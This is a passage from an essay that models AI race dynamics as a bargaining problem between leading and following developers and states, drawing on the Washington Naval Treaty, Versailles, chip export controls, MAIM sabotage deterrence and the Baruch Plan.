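Suppose, in the payoff model used so far, that the leader wins a race 70 per cent of the time and the follower 30 per cent. The risk of disaster is again 10 per cent in a race and 4 per cent under restraint, and delay lowers each side's payoff by 5 points. The no-deal payoffs, which come from racing, are then 0.9 × 70 − 10 = 53 points for the leader and 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 for the follower.

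A side with a chance s of winning under an agreement expects 96 × s − 9 points. The leader expects 53 points without a deal, so it needs a chance of at least 64.6 per cent to do as well with one. The follower expects 17 without a deal, so it needs at least 27.1 per cent, which leaves the leader at most 72.9 per cent. The bargaining range, or the terms both sides prefer to no deal, therefore gives the leader a chance of between about 65 and 73 per cent.

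| Leader's chance of winning under the deal | Leader gets (needs 53) | Follower gets (needs 17) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48.6 | 29.4 | Leader refuses |
| 65% | 53.4 | 24.6 | Both accept |
| 70% | 58.2 | 19.8 | Both accept |
| 75% | 63.0 | 15.0 | Follower refuses |

The freeze in the top row gives the two sides a combined 78 points, compared with 70 in a race. It fails because the follower gains more than the 8 extra points, which leaves the leader worse off than in a race. The two sides have only those 8 points to bargain over, and the points disappear if delay takes 9 points from each side instead of 5.

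In this example, a larger lead gets the leader better terms but does not make agreement easier. If the leader would win a race 80 per cent of the time, the range moves to between 74 and 82 per cent without getting wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues instead that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Anthropic also expects close rivals to skip precautions. If they do, a race with a large lead is less dangerous, so an agreement has less danger to remove.

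### How large the leads are

A range of terms acceptable to both sides exists only if they roughly agree on the leader's chance of winning. Suppose the leader puts that chance at 75 per cent and the follower puts it at 65. The leader then demands at least 69 per cent and the follower concedes at most 68, so no terms satisfy both. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that such disagreements can persist because each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

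Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI leave plenty of room for disagreement. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, while ChinaTalk put it at six to seven months. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote only that American systems were at least several months ahead, and called such estimates necessarily uncertain.

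The terms each side will accept depend on how far ahead it expects the leader to be if the race continues. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. If Washington expects the first and Beijing the second, each will find the other's demands unreasonable.

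Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they are closer to the case of equal rivals. But a follower that gained even two months during a pause could eliminate such a small lead.

### Terms that can bring both sides into the range

Suppose that level rivals have a 50 per cent chance each, and that each month of lead adds about 3.3 percentage points to the leader's chance, so that a six-month lead gives it 70 per cent. The leader will then accept a deal that leaves it at least 4.4 months ahead, and the follower will accept one that leaves the leader no more than 6.9 months ahead. The leader will refuse a freeze that lets the follower make up three months, because its chance would fall to 60 per cent.

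#### What the freeze covers

A cap on the size of training runs stops the leader first, while the follower can keep going until it reaches the cap. If each side has to stop where it is, the leader keeps more of its advantage. The parties could also agree on something in between, such as letting the follower train models until it is 1.5 months closer and then holding both sides there. That would leave the leader with 65 per cent.

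A freeze on chips would preserve America's advantage in computing power, which is much larger than its lead in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Even so, if the gap would otherwise keep widening, freezing it at today's ratio could be better for China than no deal.

A leader that stops releasing models loses sales, but it can also protect its lead, because competitors cannot train their own models on the answers of a model they have no access to. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for this purpose.

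If the pause covers only training, companies can keep selling their existing models. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger Manton (2026) found it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic that its billions of dollars in revenue would continue while competitors paused development. A follower without such income loses more from a delay. If it loses 10 points instead of 5, it can concede at most 68 per cent to the leader, rather than 73.

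According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Such a curb would probably slow the leader more than its followers, because the leader has the most capable models to use in its research. Followers might therefore accept it even if the agreement limited their ability to catch up in other ways.

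#### How long it lasts

If the follower closes half a month of the gap in each month of the freeze, a six-month freeze leaves the leader only three months ahead, so it refuses. A three-month freeze leaves it 4.5 months ahead, but also gives safety researchers less time. If three months lowers the risk of disaster only to 7 per cent and halves the loss from the delay, the leader gets 51 points and still refuses. If three months lowers the risk to 4 per cent, the leader gets almost 56 points and accepts. Shortening a pause therefore persuades a reluctant leader only if most of the safety benefit comes early.

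#### Sharing the gains

The 75 per cent freeze in the table leaves the follower 2 points short of accepting. If the winner had to pass 10 of its 100 points to the loser, perhaps as cheap access to the finished system, the follower would get 19.8 points and the leader 58.2, and both would accept.

Compensation can also go from follower to leader. The follower gains 12.4 points from the 60 per cent freeze, while the leader loses 4.4. The follower could offset the leader's loss with licence fees, access to its markets or a concession unrelated to AI, and still be better off.

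Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Both governments expect the controls to continue without an agreement, so keeping them gives Beijing no reason to accept one. Relaxing them is one of the few concessions that Beijing would clearly value, but Amodei rules it out because it would help China catch up.

#### Leaving and resuming

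An exit clause makes it less risky to accept terms that may turn out badly, but it also lets a party leave once it has found a way to win. The notice period should therefore be longer than the breakout time, so that the other side can respond. This works only if the parties keep to the limits until the notice period ends.

The rules for resuming can matter as much as the freeze. If both sides restart on the same day, the side that has stored up more chips and ideas gains more. A staggered restart can correct for this. If the follower has cut a six-month lead to three, letting the leader restart six weeks before the follower brings the lead back to about 4.5 months, which both sides would accept.

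Many proposals let developers resume only if they pass a safety test. If each developer may restart as soon as it passes, the one that solves its safety problems faster gets a head start. If both must wait until the slower one passes, the follower can hold back the leader by failing.

### Why a fair bargain may not last

Terms that satisfy both sides when they sign may later stop satisfying one of them. If the follower gains strength during a pause, it can threaten to restart the race unless it gets better terms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later gain by breaking.

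Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses when this difficulty prevents a deal. Two sides divide a stream of benefits, one round at a time. They can agree on today's division but cannot bind themselves to later ones, and either can fight to impose its own division, at some loss to itself. The side that is losing strength compares what it would get by fighting now with the most its rival can credibly offer. The rival can offer everything available today, plus whatever part of the future benefits it will not be strong enough to claim.

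Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. The shift is the increase in what the rising side could get by fighting, and the surplus is what both sides together save by not fighting.

In the AI example, the surplus is 8 points. Suppose that early in the pause, with most of the delay and the gain in safety still to come, the follower's chance of winning a race rises from 30 to 45 per cent. It could now get 30.5 points by racing, so it demands at least that much. That leaves the leader at most 47.5 of the 78 points that restraint is worth to both together, less than the 53 it could have had by racing at the start. A leader that foresees this never agrees to pause. The leader loses by pausing if the follower's chance rises above about 39 per cent, because the follower's payoff from racing has then grown by more than the 8-point surplus.

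Neither side has to lie or misjudge anything for this to happen. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. Chips make awkward compensation for the same reason, because those a follower receives this year would strengthen its bargaining position in next year's talks.

Powell acknowledges that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, which may be unrealistic in many conflicts. But the surplus here is small, so a gain of nine percentage points in the follower's chance of winning is enough to meet the condition.

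#### Bargaining over the source of power

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) models two states that can trade both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. War never breaks out in this model, however large or fast the expected shift in power, because the rising state can give up enough strength to make its promises believable. A follower in AI would do something similar if it accepted a limit on how far it could catch up.

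Chadefaux lists knowledge and experience among the sources of power that are hard to give up, but thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because they bring little power without material resources. Improved algorithms are knowledge of this kind, and no inspector could make researchers forget them. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that secretly kept improving its algorithms through a one-year pause could do almost three times as much with the same chips when it resumed.

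The developer would still need chips to use those algorithms, so a limit on chips might contain the damage, though how well is uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AI systems able to take over all AI research could create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It also names two obstacles: limited computing power restricts the number of experiments, and each new model could take months to train. A limit on chips would help an agreement last if these obstacles are strong, but if they are weak, one side could pull far ahead without adding chips.

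#### The disadvantage of a long agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a party that expects to deal with its rival for many years has more to lose by cheating on an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing one. The parties must choose among many possible agreements, and the longer the chosen terms will last, the more a party gains by getting better ones.

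Suppose a party gains 1 point a year from better terms and loses half a point for each month without a deal. If it is sure its rival will eventually give way, it would hold out for up to two months if the agreement lasts one year, and up to 20 months if it lasts ten.

Fearon finds this kind of bargaining in several negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, satellites could monitor many weapons, but the superpowers still argued about which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fearon points out that such cases cannot show whether bargaining or cheating is the bigger obstacle overall, because states that expect a deal to be unenforceable may never negotiate seriously.

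Tingley argues that the more a declining side values the future, the more reason it has to fight before it becomes weaker. Rivals in AI could start with a short agreement and renew it, so that neither loses much by accepting imperfect terms. But the shorter the agreement, the less a side that cheats has to lose when it ends. Holding out for better terms is also dangerous, because the race continues in the meantime.

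### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building them for ten years, scrap the ones under construction and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain each kept.

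The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's assessment was similar, which is why Hughes offered 60 per cent. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation first argued that Japan already had 70.5 per cent of the existing American strength. The proposed freeze would therefore have cut its share.

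Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the ratio over the protests of his own naval officers because he wanted good relations with the United States and relief for Japan's finances. Japan could also have fared worse without a deal, racing against a much richer country. Hughes also had an advantage in the negotiations because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it had to.

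In return, Kato obtained a ban on further fortifying many islands in the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he believed Congress would not pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. Britain accepted equality with the United States because it might have come third in a naval arms race. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, and the powers soon began to compete in building those instead.

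Chadefaux treats the Washington Naval Treaty as an example of rivals bargaining over power itself, since the United States agreed to destroy 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships before its growing fleet could overtake Britain's. The treaty's limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, so an unequal agreement can last if the follower receives something it values.

#### Why Japan left

The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Hull expressed regret in his reply, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

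The Japanese government wanted to replace the ratio with a common upper limit, according to the contemporary press report *FULL SECURITY*. Its ambassador in Washington said that Japan would scrap half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum (*NAVAL TREATY DENOUNCED*). But equal fleets would have given Japan an advantage in the Pacific, because the United States and Britain also had to defend other oceans. The Spectator (1935) concluded that Japan was really demanding unchallenged supremacy in the western Pacific. The other powers refused, and Japan walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936.

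Japanese politics had changed since 1922. Opponents in the navy began to challenge the limits openly in 1930, when another treaty extended them to smaller ships. That November, a nationalist shot and badly wounded Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the new treaty. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, which made conflict with the United States more likely.

American shipbuilding also mattered. For years, the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's actual position was better than the treaty ratio. In 1934, Congress authorised construction up to the limits. The press report *NAVAL POLICY* quotes a Japanese spokesman as saying that this caused uneasiness in Japan. As the American fleet grew, Japan's position would have fallen towards the inferior ratio it had accepted.

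The report *THE WITHDRAWAL* observed that Japan left the treaty even though it benefited more than any other power from the limits on Pacific bases. The compensation Kato had obtained was no longer enough for a government that wanted to act freely in Asia.

The two years' notice gave the other powers time to respond, since a battleship took several years to build. An AI developer that could win in six months would have little reason to honour a two-year notice period.

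### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement between two rivals does not bind other developers. In the example, the leader needs a 64.6 per cent chance of winning to accept a pause and the follower needs 27.1 per cent, a total of 91.7 per cent. If a pause raises an outsider's chance from zero to more than about 8 per cent, no terms can satisfy both. Outsiders can also prevent a deal even if they never win. If their work keeps the risk of disaster at 7 per cent, restraint is worth 69 points to the leader and follower together, compared with 70 from racing.

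In 1921, Britain did not want to be the only European power under naval limits, so France and Italy had to join. When those two refused the main limits in the 1930 treaty, Britain, the United States and Japan added a clause that let each of them build more if an outsider's new ships threatened its security. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but the parties would need to detect an outsider's progress in time to respond. They might also disagree about whether a party using the clause faced a real threat or wanted an excuse to exceed the limits.

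Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can keep using and improving the model, even if the developer later joins an agreement. Anthropic notes that users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Chinese companies have often released capable models this way, although they now seem to be keeping their best ones private.

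Other countries matter partly because they host data centres. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia, on American chips that they could not legally import into China. If the United States and China limited training only on their own territory, developers could move more of it abroad.

A party that makes concessions to one rival also becomes weaker against the others. Chadefaux shows, in a three-sided version of his model, that a state may prefer war with one neighbour to giving up strength it needs against another. An American company that slowed down to satisfy one competitor would lose ground to all the rest, and the more competitors it had, the more the concession would weaken it.

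One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If he would, his objection is about who takes part, and better terms could meet it. But he might refuse even then, because he values the benefits of AI or believes that developers can build it safely.

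Control over chips gives the United States and its allies some power to slow outsiders down. But the United States now uses that control against China, whose cooperation it would most need.

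## Negotiated restraint and imposed defeat

A leader that controls its rival's supply of chips can offer some in exchange for a pause, or keep cutting the supply until the rival falls too far behind to compete. The rival slows down either way, but it would see the first as a deal and the second as a defeat. Governments sometimes give up far more to avoid a defeat than they would have lost by accepting the terms.

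### Four tests

In an imposed defeat, pressure or force stops one side or leaves it permanently outmatched, and that side has no say in the terms. Four questions distinguish this from negotiated restraint:

- Can the weaker side refuse? It can if refusing means that the race goes on, but hardly if refusing means an attack.
- Does it have a say in the terms? A government that can only sign or reject a finished text has less of a say than one that can trade one clause for another.
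- Do the terms bind both sides? The limits can be unequal, as long as the stronger side also gives up something it could otherwise do.
- Does the weaker side keep the means to protect itself afterwards? These could be weapons, allies, or enough chips and researchers to restart its own programme.

Many agreements pass only some of these tests, but the 1922 naval treaty passed all four for Japan. Japan negotiated a ban on Pacific fortifications and kept a fleet that could dominate its own waters, and the United States scrapped ships too.

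The Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in 1919, came close to failing all four. The Allies wrote it without German negotiators, changed little in response to Germany's written objections, and threatened to resume the war if Germany did not sign. It cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft, but set no limits on the Allies' forces. Germany evaded these terms almost from the start, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and openly renounced them in 1935. Japan, by contrast, broadly kept to its battleship limits and gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty. The comparison is loose, because Germany had just lost a war and Japan had not.

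### Why similar terms can get different answers

One reason to resist an imposed deal is that the stronger side may demand more later. In the earlier example of unequal rivals, the follower gets 17 points from racing and 19.8 from a deal that leaves it a 30 per cent chance of winning, so it would accept the deal if it could still resist later demands. But suppose the deal also takes away its means of resisting, so that the leader can later cut that chance to 20 per cent, which is worth 10.2 points. The follower should then refuse if it thinks the leader is more than about 29 per cent likely to make that cut.

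A second reason is fear of what the winner will do. The example so far has treated losing as worth nothing, but a government that expects a victorious rival to overthrow it would value losing far lower. If losing is worth −50 to the follower, it needs a 29.5 per cent chance of winning to accept a deal, compared with 27.1 per cent before. Suppose the leader promises to leave the loser alone, which would halve the harm from losing. A follower that fully believes the promise would accept a 15 per cent chance of winning. If it thinks the promise is only 50 per cent likely to hold, it needs 23 per cent. A believable promise about what happens after the race can therefore be worth more to the follower than anything the two sides could gain by negotiating the length or scope of a pause.

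Domestic politics can also make a government reject terms it would otherwise accept. A leader who negotiates a concession can defend it by pointing to what the other side gave up, but one who signs under threat cannot. Matthias Erzberger signed the armistice for Germany in 1918 and later urged his colleagues to accept the Versailles terms. German nationalists hated him for this, and two of them murdered him in 1921. Negotiation gives only limited protection, though, as the shooting of the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi showed.

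### What pressure changes

Suppose the leader now tightens its chip controls, and this cuts the follower's chance of winning a race from 30 to 20 per cent. Everything else in the example stays the same.

| | Before the pressure | After the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's no-deal payoff | 53 | 62 |
| Follower's no-deal payoff | 17 | 8 |
| Leader's chance of winning under terms both accept | 65–73% | 74–82% |
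| Width of the bargaining range | 8.3 percentage points | 8.3 percentage points |

The pressure has moved 9 points from the follower to the leader. Together they still get 70 from racing and 78 from restraint, so the gain from a deal is the same 8 points. If they split that gain equally, the leader gets 66 instead of 57. Pressure can therefore benefit the leader, but in this model it doesn't make an agreement more likely. It can even rule out an existing offer, because a leader that would have accepted a 70 per cent chance last year now wants at least 74 per cent.

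#### What the example leaves out

A follower under pressure may drop its precautions to catch up. If that raises the risk of disaster in a race from 10 to 15 per cent, the leader's no-deal payoff falls back to 53, and the leader has gained nothing from the pressure. If the risk rises above 15 per cent, the leader is worse off than if it had left its rival alone. The added danger widens the bargaining range, since both sides have more to gain by stopping, but both also lose more if the talks fail.

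The follower may also attack. Suppose a strike on the leader's data centres would be worth 12 points to the follower once all its consequences are counted. If the follower has a 30 per cent chance of winning the race, it does better to race than to strike. At 20 per cent, racing is worth only 8 points, so it would rather strike. The option of striking also limits the concessions the follower can be pressured into, because it will reject any deal worth less than 12 points.

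Japan made a choice of this kind in 1941. That summer, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from American suppliers. Japanese planners expected their reserves to last about two years. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China. The Japanese government instead chose to attack that December, while it still had fuel, although several of its leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war.

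Pressure also affects how a rival interprets later offers. Suppose a leader that wants domination is 90 per cent likely to apply pressure, and one that wants mutual restraint is 45 per cent likely to. A rival that was 50 per cent confident that the leader wanted mutual restraint should be only 33 per cent confident after the leader applies pressure. The leader would then need a stronger signal to be believed than before.

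### Offers from a position of strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should first win and then negotiate. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a two-year lead would give the United States time to slow down for safety at critical moments, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for doing so.

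Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer China and others a deal. If they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. The payoff model supports part of this reasoning. In the model, a follower with only a 2 per cent chance of winning a race would accept terms that left it less than 1 per cent.

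By the four tests, however, this is close to an imposed defeat on generous terms. The follower could not realistically refuse, and after signing it would depend on the winner's restraint. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he expects tremendous incentives to strike first before one side gains a permanent lead. But the evidence that would convince Beijing it had lost would also show that it was running out of time to attack. The offer would have to reach Beijing after it had given up hope of winning but before it decided to use force.

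#### Whether the winner's promise would be believed

The guarantee of non-interference is probably the most valuable part of such a deal, but it is also the hardest to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to "trample" other countries, which would mean using a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival.

A rival that trusts the current American government can still doubt a promise it will have to rely on later, for two reasons. A penalty that deters the United States today might be trivial once AI has made it far richer and more powerful, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

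The costly signals discussed earlier also work less well here. An aggressive state on its way to dominance gains even more than a restrained one by avoiding a preventive war, so it would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make. Public promises depend on somebody punishing the country that breaks them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought.

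A stronger method is to put something valuable in escrow, so that the United States gets it back only if it keeps its word. In the payoff model, if domination were worth an extra 40 points to the winner, the deposit would have to be worth more than 40 and stay beyond the winner's reach. Another method is to build AI systems that refuse to help subjugate a country, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a refusal that reliable, how to prove it to a foreign government, or how to ensure that such a system would not help build a successor without the same restriction.

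Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which a rival isn't sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would abuse it. Several partial assurances together might be enough to prevent an attack. The rival's uncertainty is greatest before anyone has gained a decisive advantage, so their argument favours offering guarantees earlier than Aschenbrenner proposes.

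#### A coalition with conditions for joining

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI and defend each other. Other countries would have a standing offer to join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that eventually all of them will.

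This leaves an outsider freer to refuse than Aschenbrenner's plan does, and the same rules would bind every member. But China would find the conditions hard to accept. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so the Communist Party would have to change how it governs to obtain chips. Beijing would probably not share Amodei's view that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. It would also be joining under rules that others had written. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that the essay treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that shut autocracies out of their supply chains.

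Amodei would reply that the coalition is useful even if China never joins, because it leaves democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete the governments that stay outside. That may be a sound way to win, but it is a weaker way to get a rival to agree to limits, because a government that expects to be contained whatever it does about AI safety gains nothing by compromising.

#### Chip controls as leverage

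Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and calls such a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also quotes Chinese executives who say the shortage of chips is their main constraint.

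Smuggling weakens the leverage that export controls provide. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Leverage also requires a way for the other side to end the pressure. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat can coerce only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will prevent the threatened harm. None of the three policies that Anthropic recommends in its paper specifies a step Beijing could take to have the controls relaxed.

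Controls can make agreement easier if a deal would lift them. Suppose the controls shift 9 points to the leader but also take 2 points from each side, through lost sales for American chipmakers and expensive workarounds for Chinese developers. If an agreement ended both losses, the bargaining range would grow from 8.3 to 12.5 percentage points. If the controls stayed in place with or without an agreement, the range would not grow. The leader would have to weigh the benefit of lifting the controls against the risk that the released chips would help its rival catch up.

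Anthropic's paper also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's timing. It warns against calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Without a finish line, Beijing may never conclude that it has lost.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different kind of pressure in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter states from starting one. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

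The threats would escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, the poisoning of models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that such a standoff can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that both conditions can be met, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and security at most laboratories is lax. They mainly want to deter fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

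MAIM does unusually well on two of the four tests because it restrains both sides and leaves each with the means to stop the other. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows a country's own development along with its rival's, while racing speeds up both. But nobody negotiates the terms, and a state that refuses them can expect an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recalls a 2023 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that would add an agreement. Countries would sign a moratorium and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it, even in a country that had not signed. The signatories would have accepted the rule being enforced, but a country outside the agreement could still be attacked for breaking it.

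#### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses about as much by halting its programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. In the payoffs for equal rivals, for example, a developer gets 44 points if both sides hold back and 76.7 if it races alone. If sabotage would only return it to 44, it loses nothing by trying to race. To deter it, sabotage must leave it worse off than holding back would. If sabotage would leave it with 30 points, the threat deters it only when sabotage is at least 70 per cent likely to succeed.

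Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing would bring further losses, because rivals would keep escalating and the developer would have to spend heavily on protecting itself. They also think sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter, because it can slow the project and show how seriously other states take it.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND colleague of Rehman's, doubts that the threat is credible at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to strike, and that each would study the other's progress "with an intensity verging on paranoia". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the strategy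 assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they say any race for superintelligence carries this danger. They argue that without agreed warnings and limits, frightened states would attack anyway. Whether they are right depends on how many states would consider an attack if no state had made it official policy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. If he is right, making sabotage official policy could create a fear that does not yet exist.

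David Abecassis, another critic, warns that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect the rules of engagement to be less clear than they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also question whether any state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

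#### Protecting data centres

The two camps disagree most directly about defence. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on first strikes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, through measures modelled on those that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja would see extensive hardening as evidence that a state intended to dominate.

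Companies will harden their projects somewhat anyway, since they also need to protect their models from theft. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone and be dangerously unstable. Anthropic and OpenAI's security work in 2026 is a small step toward such resistance.

The evidence from past sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran is far weaker than the United States, and a great power could retaliate much more severely. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed one route to a bomb but gave Iraq a stronger reason to look for another, and Saddam Hussein then started a larger, secret weapons programme.

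Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to agreement, because states will not accept inspections without a strong reason. In the payoff model, a threat could supply that reason by lowering what both sides expect from racing, which would widen the bargaining range in a way that one-sided pressure does not. But the threat would also make each side more worried that inspectors were collecting targets, as inspectors in Iraq did.

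### Bargaining before either side is ahead

A third group wants governments to negotiate while the outcome is still open. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response. Brakel (2024) had already replied to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle* that cooperation with China would serve the American national interest better than an adversarial strategy.

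One argument for an early deal is that it can act as insurance. Suppose losing is worth −50 points to either side, and both consider promising that the winner will not dominate the loser. The promise halves the loser's harm but takes 10 points from the winner's prize. Two equal rivals under an agreement would each gain about 7 points from the promise on average, since neither knows which will need the protection. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would lose about 3 points on average and prefer not to promise, as would any side with more than a 71 per cent chance. The promise is therefore easiest to secure before either side has a clear lead, even though the side that falls behind will want it most.

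Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty in a close race is fanciful. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military and economic supremacy is at stake. He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have changed little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a few would make a country dominant.

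The analogy does not fit every AI agreement. If a limit holds both sides well short of superintelligence, a side that cheats is still far from being able to dominate the other, which has time to notice. If the limit is just below superintelligence, Aschenbrenner's objection is much stronger. A second advantage of negotiating early is therefore that it allows a larger safety margin, although governments then know less about which activities they need to restrict. The United States and China also would not start as equals today, given the American advantage in chips.

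### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it tried to negotiate from strength over them. It had about nine that summer. A committee chaired by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have warning and plants of their own.

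President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. Under his proposal, countries would first agree on a system of control and put it into effective operation, with penalties in place. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

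Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All states would sign a ban on making, storing and using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months after the ban took effect. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violations by its own citizens. Committees would discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would remain.

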